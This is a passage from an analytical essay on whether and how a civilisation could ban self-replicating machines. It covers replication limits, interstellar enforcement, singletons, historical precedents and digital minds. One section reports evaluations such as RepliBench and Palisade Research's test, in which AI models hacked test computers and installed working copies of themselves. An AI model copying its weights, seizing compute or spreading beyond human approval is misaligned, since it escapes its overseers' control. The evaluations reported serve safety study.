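2. A second counter sets how many offspring it may build, normally two.
3. The parent assembles a blank memory for each offspring, with a tail as short as its own has become.
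4. It copies the instructions into the new memory.

The parent must lose a ring when it reproduces. A dividing cell becomes two new cells, both with shortened telomeres, but a parent machine still exists after building its offspring. If only the offspring had shorter tails, the parent could keep reproducing forever. Ellery prefers removing a physical ring to changing a number in software because a software fault could change the number back.

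If every machine builds r offspring in each of i generations, the final population is

P = (1 + r)^i

With two offspring per generation, 13 rings allow about 1.6 million machines, which is roughly what Ellery wants for the Moon. Reaching a similar number takes 20 or 21 generations with one offspring and a little over ten with three.

Ellery thinks the tail is reliable when each machine builds only one offspring per generation. Building two requires the second counter. If that counter sticks, the parent keeps building offspring without removing another ring. He calls this exactly analogous to cancer, in which cells escape their own limit on division.

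If every machine inherited the stuck counter and built one offspring per round, the tail would still end each line of descent after 13 generations, but the number of offspring per parent would have no limit. After 30 rounds there would be about 314 million machines, some 200 times the intended maximum.

Cancer cells can also rebuild the counter. Ellery reports that 85 to 90 per cent of human tumours have active telomerase, an enzyme that lengthens telomeres. Most of the rest copy DNA from one telomere to another. The body cannot do without telomerase, because the cells that produce eggs and sperm need it. A replicator has no such need, so its designers can leave out any mechanism for lengthening the tail. But it must be able to make memory rings for its offspring, so it will always have the materials for a longer tail.

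As a last safeguard, Ellery would store a computer virus in the machine's memory. If the second counter began a third round, the virus would rewrite the stored settings for the machine's control circuits so that a network could do little except reproduce its own settings. Any offspring built from those settings would be unable to function. Ellery prefers this to setting every connection to zero because he worries that tiny metal whiskers could grow across the gaps and reconnect the circuits.

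If the counter sticks in one copy in a million and the virus fails one time in a thousand, one copy in a billion escapes both. Ellery's lunar project would then have about a 0.16 per cent chance of an escape, while a mission of 10^11 copies would produce around 100 escapes. These figures assume that the two safeguards fail independently, but Ellery keeps the virus in the same kind of magnetic memory as the instructions, so one fault in that memory might disable both.

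Error correction could also interfere with the counter. Once the blank rings run out, the next removal would damage the instructions, but a code designed to repair missing data might restore them. Designers could leave the tail of blank rings unprotected by the code, but then errors in the tail would go uncorrected.

A more basic problem for interstellar probes is that limiting their generations also limits how far they can travel. With ten-light-year hops, a tail of 24 rings would stop the probes 240 light years from home. A tail long enough for the 10,000 generations needed to cross the galaxy would permit 3^10,000 probes, which is too many to be a useful limit.

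A shared quota would avoid this. The first probe might carry 10^11 permits, use one for each copy and divide the rest with its offspring, so the limit on total copies would stay the same however many generations it took. But if the permits are stored as data, the fault they are meant to guard against can also duplicate them, by making a parent give its offspring the full quota and still keep it.

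### Enforcing a rule across light years

Rules also have to be enforced against people who ignore them. Inspectors might reach an illegal replicator on their own planet in hours or days, but across interstellar distances both the news and the response would take much longer to arrive.

Suppose someone builds an illegal replicator 1,000 light years from the authorities. They learn of it after 1,000 years, and their ships, flying at a tenth of the speed of light, take another 10,000 years to get there. If the machines double every 500 years, they double 22 times in those 11,000 years, which makes about four million copies.

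| Distance in light years | Years until the news arrives | Years until ships arrive | Copies by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 500 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,100 | 5 |
| 500 | 500 | 5,500 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 4 million |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 22,000 | 18 trillion |

Faster ships would help a great deal. Ships travelling at half the speed of light would reach a breach 1,000 light years away 3,000 years after it began and find about 64 copies. Faster replicators would remove that advantage. Freitas's factory doubles every 52 years, so it could grow more than 500,000-fold before news of the breach arrived.

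The calculation also assumes that someone sees the breach as soon as it happens. A factory of a few hundred tonnes would be very hard to detect from 1,000 light years away, so the authorities would probably need an observer in the same system.

The copies could also spread before the authorities' ships arrived. Probes that left the site at once, at a tenth of the speed of light, would reach the authorities' home 10,000 years after the breach, which is 1,000 years before the authorities' ships reached the site. The authorities would have 9,000 years of warning, and they might do better to use that time to prepare their defenses than to mount a distant raid.

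Enforcers can arrive within one doubling time only if they start no more than about 45 light years away, so they have to be in place before anyone breaks the rule. They could be machines sent ahead for the purpose, or the local inhabitants, if every settlement belongs to a single order that upholds the rule.

### A single authority everywhere

Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and controls the major features of its territory. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

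Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it can solve problems that rival powers cannot. It could prevent arms races, including races to build weapons with nanotechnology, and the wasteful race to colonise space that he feared. Both are relevant to replicators, because a state that would gladly give them up may still build them if it expects its rivals to. Under a singleton, it would have no such rivals.

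A singleton could be a democratic republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. None of them could directly control distant settlements, because an order to a settlement 1,000 light years away takes 1,000 years to arrive. Local agents would have to act alone and still reach the same decisions. They might be identical machines, or people who share the same values.

Bostrom also describes a moral code whose followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can tell who else does, joining is in everyone's interest, so the code enforces itself. Such a code might work well for restricting replicators on one planet, where a violator would lose customers and suppliers. It would work less well between stars, where there is little physical trade to lose and a group with a working replicator can make most of what it needs.

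The code would also have to last as long as the civilisation. If a million settlements each have a one in a million chance per century of abandoning it, on average one will abandon it every century. Keeping values the same at every star is much like keeping a replicator's limit intact through every copy.

The great danger of a singleton is bad government. When an ordinary state goes wrong, its neighbours may overtake it or intervene, its people can leave, and successful societies elsewhere offer a model for reform. Bostrom points out that a singleton has none of these remedies. With good enough surveillance and mind control, it might last forever, and he had already listed a permanent repressive world government as an existential risk.

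Suppose a singleton would cut the risk of destruction by replicators from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. If it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, the total risk of destruction or tyranny would be 10.9 per cent, slightly higher than before. The singleton would make the civilisation safer only if the chance of tyranny were below about 9 per cent.

Bostrom thinks a singleton need not be oppressive, because it could permit a wide variety of societies and enforce only a few security rules, so discreetly that people would hardly notice it. But finding a small replicator in a private workshop requires the ability to look inside every workshop. Rulers who acquired that ability only to enforce a ban on replicators could use it to enforce any other rule they liked.

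He also thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. If one forms for other reasons, the danger of tyranny will exist with or without a ban on replicators, and a ban will add much less to that danger.

### Guardian replicators

The other proposal is to station a machine at every star before anyone else gets there. It would watch the system and destroy any unauthorised replicator while there were only one or two. Sending hunters afterwards would be much less effective because, as in Wiley's argument about mutant predators, hunters that start later and fly no faster cannot overtake an expanding front in every direction.

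Guarding every star in the galaxy would take about 10^11 machines, so the culture would probably have to build self-replicating guardians despite its own ban. These guardians would be prone to the same copying errors as any other self-replicating probe, and they would carry weapons. An exploration probe that lost its limits on replication might consume a system by accident, but a fault in a guardian's target list would be enough to make it a berserker.

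Guardians could also make mistakes while working normally. If each had a one in a billion chance per century of mistaking a legal factory for a replicator and attacking it, 10^11 guardians would make about 100 such attacks every century. A neighbouring civilisation might reasonably treat the arrival of armed replicators as an invasion, whatever their makers said about them.

If the guardians missed an outbreak at the start, they might not be able to stop it later. Guardians that lived only off their targets would leave many survivors, as the predators did in Forgan's simulations. Guardians that could live on asteroids might wipe out their targets, as they did in Chen and colleagues' model, but would then keep multiplying without limit. Guardians with a cap on replication would be safer, but a runaway population might outnumber them.

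Accurate copying creates a similar problem. Ellery considers it essential for preventing an evolutionary arms race between predator and prey probes. The guardians' makers can protect their own machines from mutation, but they can't control how accurately the runaways copy themselves. The runaways could evolve ways to hide or fight back while the guardians stayed the same by design. New designs from home could take thousands of years to arrive.

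A culture that wanted to guard only part of the galaxy could avoid replication by building its guardians at home. Stations able to respond within 45 light years could each cover about 1,600 stars, so the whole galaxy would need more than 60 million of them. At one launch a day, that would take about 170,000 years, plus travel, and the early stations would wear out long before the last ones left. Benford's sphere of 1,000 light years would need at least 11,000 stations, which a culture could launch in about 30 years at the same rate. If each lasted 1,000 years, the culture would have to build about 11 replacements a year for as long as it wanted to enforce the rule.

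## What human societies have done about replicators so far

People have had to make rules about several things that copy themselves or might one day do so, including engineered bacteria, molecular machines, mirror-image organisms and AI models. Nobody has yet had to decide what to do about a machine that builds copies of itself from rock, because no such machine exists. The existing rules are all recent and few have faced a serious test, but they are the only direct evidence of how a technological culture treats replicators.

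### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus can cause tumours in rodents, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Other biologists asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and multiplied, and Berg postponed the experiment.

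In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, acting as a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The request had no legal force, but no one is known to have ignored it.

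The pause in experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and replaced it with graded precautions. Experiments that seemed riskier required better-sealed laboratories and weaker bacteria. A few, such as those with DNA from the most dangerous germs, stayed off limits.

The weakened bacteria were an early use of what Freitas and Merkle call a vitamin. Roy Curtiss's laboratory in Alabama bred a strain, χ1776, that would die without two substances it could not make.

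The rules became binding in June 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made them a condition of its research grants. Private companies did not have to follow them, though many promised to. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, went further and halted the riskier experiments there until early 1977.

Compliance was good but imperfect. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved one. The breach posed little danger, but it happened within a year of the rules, in a field with few laboratories, as soon as researchers were close to a valuable product.

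The NIH relaxed the rules in stages from 1979, after tests suggested that the weakened strains survived poorly outside the laboratory and that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared. By 1982 US regulators had approved human insulin made by bacteria. Biologists learned that the risk was low by doing the experiments under containment, which a full ban would have prevented. A full ban on replicators would likewise prevent engineers from measuring how often copying errors lead to runaway replication.

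The organisers of Asilomar left deliberate misuse off the agenda. Governments had dealt with it in the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month after the meeting and forbids states to develop or stockpile germs as weapons. The treaty is binding but has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union, one of its three sponsoring governments, ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted only in 1992.

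A voluntary pause held among scientists who mostly wanted it, while a binding treaty failed to restrain a government that expected its rivals to cheat. The treaty's failure is more worrying for the control of replicators, because self-copying organisms are easy to hide and the breach lasted about 17 years even though the other parties had strong reason to look for it.

### Molecular machines

The best-known call to give up replicators came from Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Joy thought self-replication made genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A bomb explodes only once, he wrote, "but one bot can become many". He proposed that people stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge, which he called relinquishment, with inspections to check compliance and an ethical oath for scientists.

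Relinquishment would restrict much more than a ban on replicators, because it also covers research that might lead to them. It is therefore fully open to von Neumann's objection that dangerous technologies are too entangled with useful ones to be removed separately. Joy's main precedent was the United States' 1969 decision to give up biological weapons, which is an awkward example because the Soviet Union went on to expand its own biological weapons program in secret.

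The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that Drexler co-founded, preferred a narrower rule. Its guidelines, developed from a 1999 workshop, would forbid replicators that can copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. They also discourage designs that can evolve and recommend that developers be able to trace every copy. In his 2000 paper on grey goo, Freitas called for a stricter rule, an immediate international moratorium on building free-foraging replicators in non-biological hardware, with an exemption for computer simulations.

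Neither proposal had legal force. Nobody has broken either one, but nobody has been able to, so this is little evidence of whether people would obey such a rule once they could break it. Similarly, the absence of alien probes could mean that other civilizations chose not to build them or that none were able to.

In 2003, after newspapers had taken up the grey goo story, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. The two academies reported in July 2004 that they had seen no evidence that self-replicating machines of this kind would be possible in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned about nanoparticles, which factories were already producing. They recommended, for example, that nobody use loose nanoparticles to clean up polluted ground until researchers knew more about the effects.

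The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which the United States enacted in December 2003, addressed self-replicating machines only by requiring a study of whether they and several other possible developments needed standards or guidelines. A related 2006 review by the National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how well molecular manufacturing would eventually work.

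Both governments put off deciding until the machines looked feasible. Waiting took little effort and was probably sensible in 2004, when Drexler himself was arguing that industry did not need free-living replicators. It would be a poor policy for a technology that goes from infeasible to widespread within a few years, because governments would make the rules too late.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth is built almost entirely from one form of each. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. None exists, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026), from the research organisation RAND, suggests that scientists might be able to create one in the next ten to 30 years.

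A mirror bacterium would be a full replicator, able to feed and multiply without help. The immune systems of people, animals and plants recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, as do the natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check, so both might fail against a mirror version. It might then spread until it ran out of food.

In December 2024, 38 scientists described this danger in the journal *Science*. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless strong new evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They did not oppose work on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

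CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that scientists discussed mirror biology in February 2025 at a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, and at conferences in Paris and Manchester later that year. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, which can only advise, recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium.

By the middle of 2026, few people openly disagreed with the goal of preventing mirror life. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" on that verdict, but adds that preventing mirror life is proving harder than people might think. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reports that some scientists were pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions on the research. In November, RAND still described the policy discussions as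 emerging.

Part of the difficulty is deciding where to draw the line. Mirror molecules may lead to better medicines, but some of the skills needed to make them would also help someone make a mirror organism. The same problem arises with factories that make 99 per cent of their own parts.

Mirror life is the human case closest to what Sagan and Newman predicted. Experts saw the danger before anyone could build a mirror organism, judged that the benefits did not justify the risk, and recommended not building one. This supports Sagan and Newman's premises that a culture can foresee this kind of threat and that it may put survival first. Their premise that the rule will hold is still untested, because nobody can build a mirror organism yet.

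### AI models that can copy themselves

An AI model replicates by copying its weights, the numbers that define it, to another computer and running them there. This is only partial replication, but it is the only case here where people wrote rules first and the ability followed within two years.

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and agreed on several non-binding "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed a call that asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026 and gave self-replication as an example.

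*RepliBench*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, tests AI models on 86 tasks covering four stages of self-replication: getting money and computing power, getting hold of the model's weights, installing them elsewhere, and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. *RepliBench* concludes that the models did not yet pose a credible threat but were improving rapidly.

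AI models' success rates on the UK AI Security Institute's self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The leading models were better at the early stages, such as getting computing power and money, than at installing themselves and keeping their access. At that time the Institute had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

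These figures can mislead because the tests use simplified settings and measure each stage separately. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a model that fails the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but one that passes them all might still fail to combine them.

Palisade Research's *Language models can autonomously hack* followed in May 2026 with a more direct test, in which models broke into vulnerable computers on a test network and installed working copies of themselves, which could then do the same to other machines. The results depended heavily on the model.

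| Model doing the copying | Weights it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 6–19% |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the top success rate rose from 6 per cent to 81 per cent in a year. But Claude and GPT were copying Qwen, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The test did not show that they could extract their own weights, which are stored on their makers' servers.

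This also affects how far a chain could go. If Claude starts one, the first new copy is a Qwen model, so the next step succeeds at Qwen's rate. At a 33 per cent success rate, each copy would have to make just over three attempts on average for the population to grow. At 6 per cent, it would need about 17. Real computers may be much better defended than the test machines, in which case each copy would need even more attempts.

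These Qwen models have crossed the Beijing group's red line if it is read literally, because they copied themselves without human help, although researchers had set them the task. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that outside experts were more concerned about criminals using AI agents than about AI acting out of control. Their view offers little reassurance to anyone designing a ban, because a ban has to prevent deliberate release too.

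### What companies and governments have done about it

The companies that build the leading AI models wrote their own rules on self-replication and later changed them. Anthropic's first safety policy, in September 2023, treated early signs of autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. Thirteen months later, the company replaced that trigger with a broader check on autonomous abilities. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, included self-replication in one of its main risk categories. In April 2025, OpenAI moved it to a list of subjects for further research, for which there were no fixed thresholds.

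The companies may have had good reasons for these changes, since replication is only one way for a capable model to do harm. But they made them while models' ability to replicate was growing quickly, and they didn't need anyone else's agreement. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) cites promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause if danger arose, and accuses the companies of not keeping them.

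The campaign group ControlAI made a related complaint. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the most dangerous rating in its framework, in one of its models. Soon afterwards, according to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that the company had dismantled the team responsible for such assessments. ControlAI and Sanders both want much tighter rules, so neither is neutral, but company rules clearly depend on the company remaining willing to apply them.

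Law has been slower. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, mentions models that make copies of themselves as a possible large-scale risk. The binding part requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce such risks, but it does not forbid models that can replicate. In the United States, the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from the office of Rep. Sherman, describes a bill that names self-replication. Like the nanotechnology law of 2003, the bill would fund research, in this case into how to monitor and prevent self-replication, without restricting anything.

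The most severe proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities at most tasks or could overpower humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department had written rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Offenders could spend up to 20 years in prison.

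The bill also covers any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) adds the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, and to bypass restrictions and hack into computers. None of these is self-replication, and the sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not mention it either. The hacking trait would cover the models in Palisade's test, but it might not cover a model that could only copy itself onto rented computers.

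Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw products companies are already building, because today's models already have some of these traits by the sponsors' description. Unlike a ban on mirror life, which nobody can make, the bill would shut down existing work.

The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and repeated his opposition to international control of AI. Casar told reporters that some people, including in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. They object that a ban binds only those who accept it.

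### How copying software differs from building hardware

Copying software is far quicker than copying a physical machine. The "27B" in Qwen3.6-27B stands for 27 billion weights, which take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. An ordinary gigabit connection could send them in about seven minutes, whereas Freitas's factory would need 500 years to build a ship. Mutation is also a much smaller concern for a file than for a machine that has to make its own tools.

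But the copies soon run out of computers, since 20 doublings would fill a million of them. People could also switch the machines off, though Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports researchers' warning that shutting down one infected computer would not be enough if the AI had already copied itself elsewhere.

Software has produced a mild case of runaway replication. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that spread from computer to computer across the early internet. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris worried that administrators would make their machines falsely report one, so he programmed it to install itself anyway one time in seven. This was often enough that copies piled up and brought thousands of machines to a halt. A court later sentenced Morris to probation,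 community service and a fine of about $10,000.

The worm is a small example of what Sagan and Newman feared, a replicator whose built-in limit failed because its maker had misjudged it. Punishing Morris could not recall the copies, and laws like the one used against him have not stopped other people from writing worms.

A general ban on copying AI would make little sense, because companies sell AI by running many copies of it, and they may also improve it that way. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* points out that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI research, and that copied systems running in parallel could add the equivalent of millions more. Rules therefore have to distinguish permitted from forbidden copying, a distinction that is harder to enforce than a ban on all copies.

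Training is easier to monitor because a new leading model takes enormous computing power that few organisations have, which is why the Sanders bill sets its threshold by the number of operations used in training. Once the weights are public, anyone can keep a copy, and there is no reliable way to recover every copy by a later rule. A culture that wanted to control industrial replicators might face the same problem if the first machine were hard to build but its design were easy to send.

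### What made restraint easier

Restraint seems to have worked best where few people could break the rule and they had little to gain by doing so.

| Case | Who could break the rule | What they gave up by obeying |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | A limited number of laboratories | Seven months of work |
| Biological weapons treaty | Any government with a serious programme | A possible military advantage |
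| Guidelines on molecular replicators | Nobody | Nothing yet |
| Proposed halt to mirror life | Nobody yet | Some research projects |
| Red line on self-copying AI | AI companies, and later anyone with a capable downloadable model | Part of a large and growing industry |

It also helped when people could picture the harm. None of these restrictions required a disaster first, but the biologists in 1974 and 2024 could describe how an organism might escape, multiply and make people ill. The case against molecular replicators was weaker in this respect because experts disagreed about whether the machines were possible. Opinions about AI are similarly divided, even among the people building it.

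An industrial replicator would probably resemble recombinant DNA at first, when few groups could build one, and become more like AI as the design spread and profits grew. The best time for a ban would therefore be early, before any firm's business depended on replicators. Factories that import their last few parts would make a ban easier, because firms could earn most of the profit without a full replicator. A military rival would make a ban harder, as the Soviet programme did.

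None of this experience covers anything like the lifetime of a long-lived culture. Suppose that a ban has the same small chance of failing each year. If it has lasted T years without failing, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence only that

yearly chance of failure < 3/T

The halt to mirror life has lasted two years. Fifty years without a breach would show that the chance of one is below about 6 per cent a year. To have even odds of lasting 10,000 years, a ban needs a yearly chance of breach below 0.007 per cent, and demonstrating that by experience alone would take some 43,000 years without a breach.

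The cases are also not independent. They all come from one species within about fifty years, and the mirror life warning drew on Asilomar. A different culture, or a later human one, might do better or worse.

These cases show how often people revise their rules. The NIH began relaxing its rules within three years, and Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote theirs within a year and a half. Revision is often wise, as it was for recombinant DNA, but a ban meant to be permanent has to survive every review.

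## What a ban would cost a population of copyable minds

A copyable mind, such as an uploaded person or a conscious AI, runs on a computer that can duplicate it. A society of such minds would have more to weigh when reviewing a ban on self-replicating machines, because the ban could also limit their ability to have children and move away.

Nobody has yet uploaded a person, and some philosophers doubt that software can be conscious. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that it can, and that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be. If they are right, a ban could mean the loss of a great many lives, rather than just some useful machines.

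### Settlers and probes on the same ships

Wiley argues that a computerised civilisation could settle the galaxy about as fast as probes could explore it, because its citizens could travel on the same ships as the instruments. When a ship arrives, some of its machinery starts building a home for the colony while the rest starts on the next ships, which leave as soon as an exploring probe's copies would have. Most of the dispute over replicating probes instead treats exploration and settlement as separate, with probes going first and living colonists following much more slowly.

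A ban on replicators would restrict a civilisation of copyable minds much more than a biological one. Biological parents could still have children under a ban because they need no factory. A software mind needs a computer to run each child, and computers wear out, so a permanent settlement needs a supply of new ones. A settlement at another star would have to make every part locally, and the ability to do that would in effect make it a replicator.

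A ban would keep copyable minds within range of deliveries from home. They could also have only as many descendants as permitted factories could build computers for.

### Copying a mind and building a computer

Copying a mind onto an existing computer is quick and uses almost no new material. Runaway replication also requires building more computers, which takes mines, factories and energy.

The two activities are hard to separate economically. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that people can keep building hardware as long as its output pays for its manufacture. Suppose a new computer costs as much as the mind running on it can save in a year. Each mind could then buy a computer for one copy every year, and the population would double annually while materials and energy lasted. The minds and their factories would together be a replicator, as a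 human society with its farms and workshops is, even if no single machine could copy itself.

A ban on every system able to reproduce itself would therefore forbid the society that passed it. To be workable, the ban has to cover something narrower, such as a package of machinery that can reproduce itself without outside help and is small enough to hide or launch. An ordinary economy spread across thousands of sites is much easier to watch and stop.

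Copying minds onto existing computers could still affect safety indirectly. If one person in a million would build an illegal replicator given the chance, and that person made a million copies of themselves, there would be a million more potential culprits. Copied minds might also seize a factory. These are reasons to restrict who can control factories, or to limit the copying of minds that control them. They are weak reasons to stop a mind without such control, such as a poet, from copying itself onto a spare computer.

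Inspectors would have to search workshops and also the computers on which people live and think. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a software inspector that has full access, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then erases its memory of everything else. Its code would be public so that everyone could check it. This might make searches less intrusive than any by human police, but anyone who could secretly alter the inspector would have access to everybody.

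### Size against survival

A ban that kept a civilisation small but safe would give up a large population for a long future. Suppose that a ban holds the population at one unit, which could be a billion minds or a trillion, with a 0.01 per cent risk of extinction per century. Without the ban, the civilisation uses replicators to grow to 1,000 units but faces a 1 per cent risk. If the population and the risk stay constant,

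expected total = population / risk per century

| | With a ban | With expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1 unit | 1,000 units |
| Risk of extinction per century | 0.01% | 1% |
| Expected duration | 10,000 centuries | 100 centuries |
| Expected total | 10,000 unit-centuries | 100,000 unit-centuries |
| Chance of surviving 1,000 centuries | 90% | 0.004% |

Expansion produces ten times as much life, but it is almost certain to end within 100,000 years. The better policy depends on what a civilisation should care about.

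The total view in population ethics adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. If all the lives are equally good, it favours expansion, and would still favour it at any risk below 10 per cent a century. The larger civilisation has a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten centuries, by which time its total welfare passes the expected total under a ban, so the result does not depend on an unlikely outcome.

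This lead shrinks if copies count for less than originals. Bostrom and Shulman think that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, but they also note that an exact copy may be another instance of the same person rather than a new person. If the extra 999 units were all copies of the first, and each counted for less than about a tenth of an original, the ban would be better on the total view.

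The average view ranks outcomes by how well life goes per person, however many people there are. If both policies give people equally good lives of ordinary length, they rank nearly equally. But copyable minds need not age, so extinction might be their main cause of death. Each mind could then expect to live for 10,000 centuries under the ban and 100 centuries without it, and average welfare over whole lifetimes would be much higher under the ban.

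A person-affecting view gives priority to people who already exist and places little or no value on creating more. Existing minds would also prefer 10,000 centuries without expansion to 100 with it, unless expansion made each century more than 100 times as good. The same risk would matter far less to people who lived for only one century, because expansion would shorten their expected lifespan by about half a per cent, and a slightly better life would make up for that.

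On these figures, someone who puts the civilisation's survival above everything else would choose the ban, whatever the size of the population.

The ranking changes if staying together is itself dangerous. Settling many worlds protects a civilisation from disasters that strike one world at a time. Suppose expansion removes that danger completely, leaving a 1 per cent risk from replicators and anything else that could reach every world. A civilisation under a ban would face the local disasters on top of its original 0.01 per cent risk.

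| Added risk per century from staying in one place | Expected total under the ban | Chance of surviving 1,000 centuries under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 unit-centuries | 90% |
| 0.1% | 910 unit-centuries | 33% |
| 0.99% | 100 unit-centuries | 0.004% |
| 2% | 50 unit-centuries | 1 in 660 million |

If local disasters bring an added risk of 0.99 per cent, the two policies are equally safe. If the added risk is higher, expansion gives more lives, longer lives and a better chance of survival, so it is the better choice on every view above. The choice is difficult only while local disasters are less dangerous than replicators.

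The philosopher Émile Torres argued in Nautilus that colonising space could make annihilation more likely rather than less, drawing on evolutionary biology and international relations theory. A published reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this Hobbesian picture of warring colonies largely flawed. It warns that taking such arguments too seriously could delay or prevent a flourishing future in space. If Torres is right, the 1 per cent figure for expansion is too low even with perfectly safe replicators.

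### The cost of waiting

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the best-known estimate of what a civilisation loses by not expanding. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. Bostrom used an estimate that computers powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and assumed that simulating a human brain takes about 10^17. Each star could then support 10^25 minds and the supercluster 10^38. If a life lasts a century, every century of delay loses 10^38 potential lives, or about 3 × 10^28 every second, which Bostrom rounded up to 10^29.

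The loss would be much smaller if the people were biological. At ten billion people per star, the supercluster could hold 10^23, and each second of delay would mean about 3 × 10^13 fewer lives. Ellery uses a version of this lower figure in one of his arguments for interstellar expansion by replicating probes. On Bostrom's assumptions, the loss is 10^15 times greater if the citizens are software.

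Bostrom concluded that someone who wants to maximise total welfare should put safety well ahead of speed, even though these numbers seem to call for the greatest possible haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would use up no more than 1 per cent of the time available, while extinction would lose all of it. He therefore judged that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

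At that exchange rate, a 1,000-year moratorium on replicators would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than one in a million. Waiting for better error correction or a safer design could easily reduce the risk by more than that.

The argument does not support a permanent ban. A ban that kept a civilisation at one star for ever would give up all but one part in 10^13 of the supercluster. Someone who judged only by expected lives would prefer to lift the ban even if expansion had only a one in a trillion chance of success. By Bostrom's definition, the ban could itself be an existential catastrophe, because the loss of potential would be permanent.

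Few people would accept odds like that, and reasonably so, because one star could support 10^25 software minds, 100 times as many people as the whole supercluster could hold in biological form. A civilisation that stayed at one star would lose most of what it could have had, but it would hardly be a failure.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) reject the view that likely futures are all either extremely good or close to worthless, which would make reducing existential risk the only priority. They argue that the values and institutions a society locks in can also make its long-term future much better or worse. On their view, it would matter a great deal who wrote a permanent ban and whether anyone could later repeal it.

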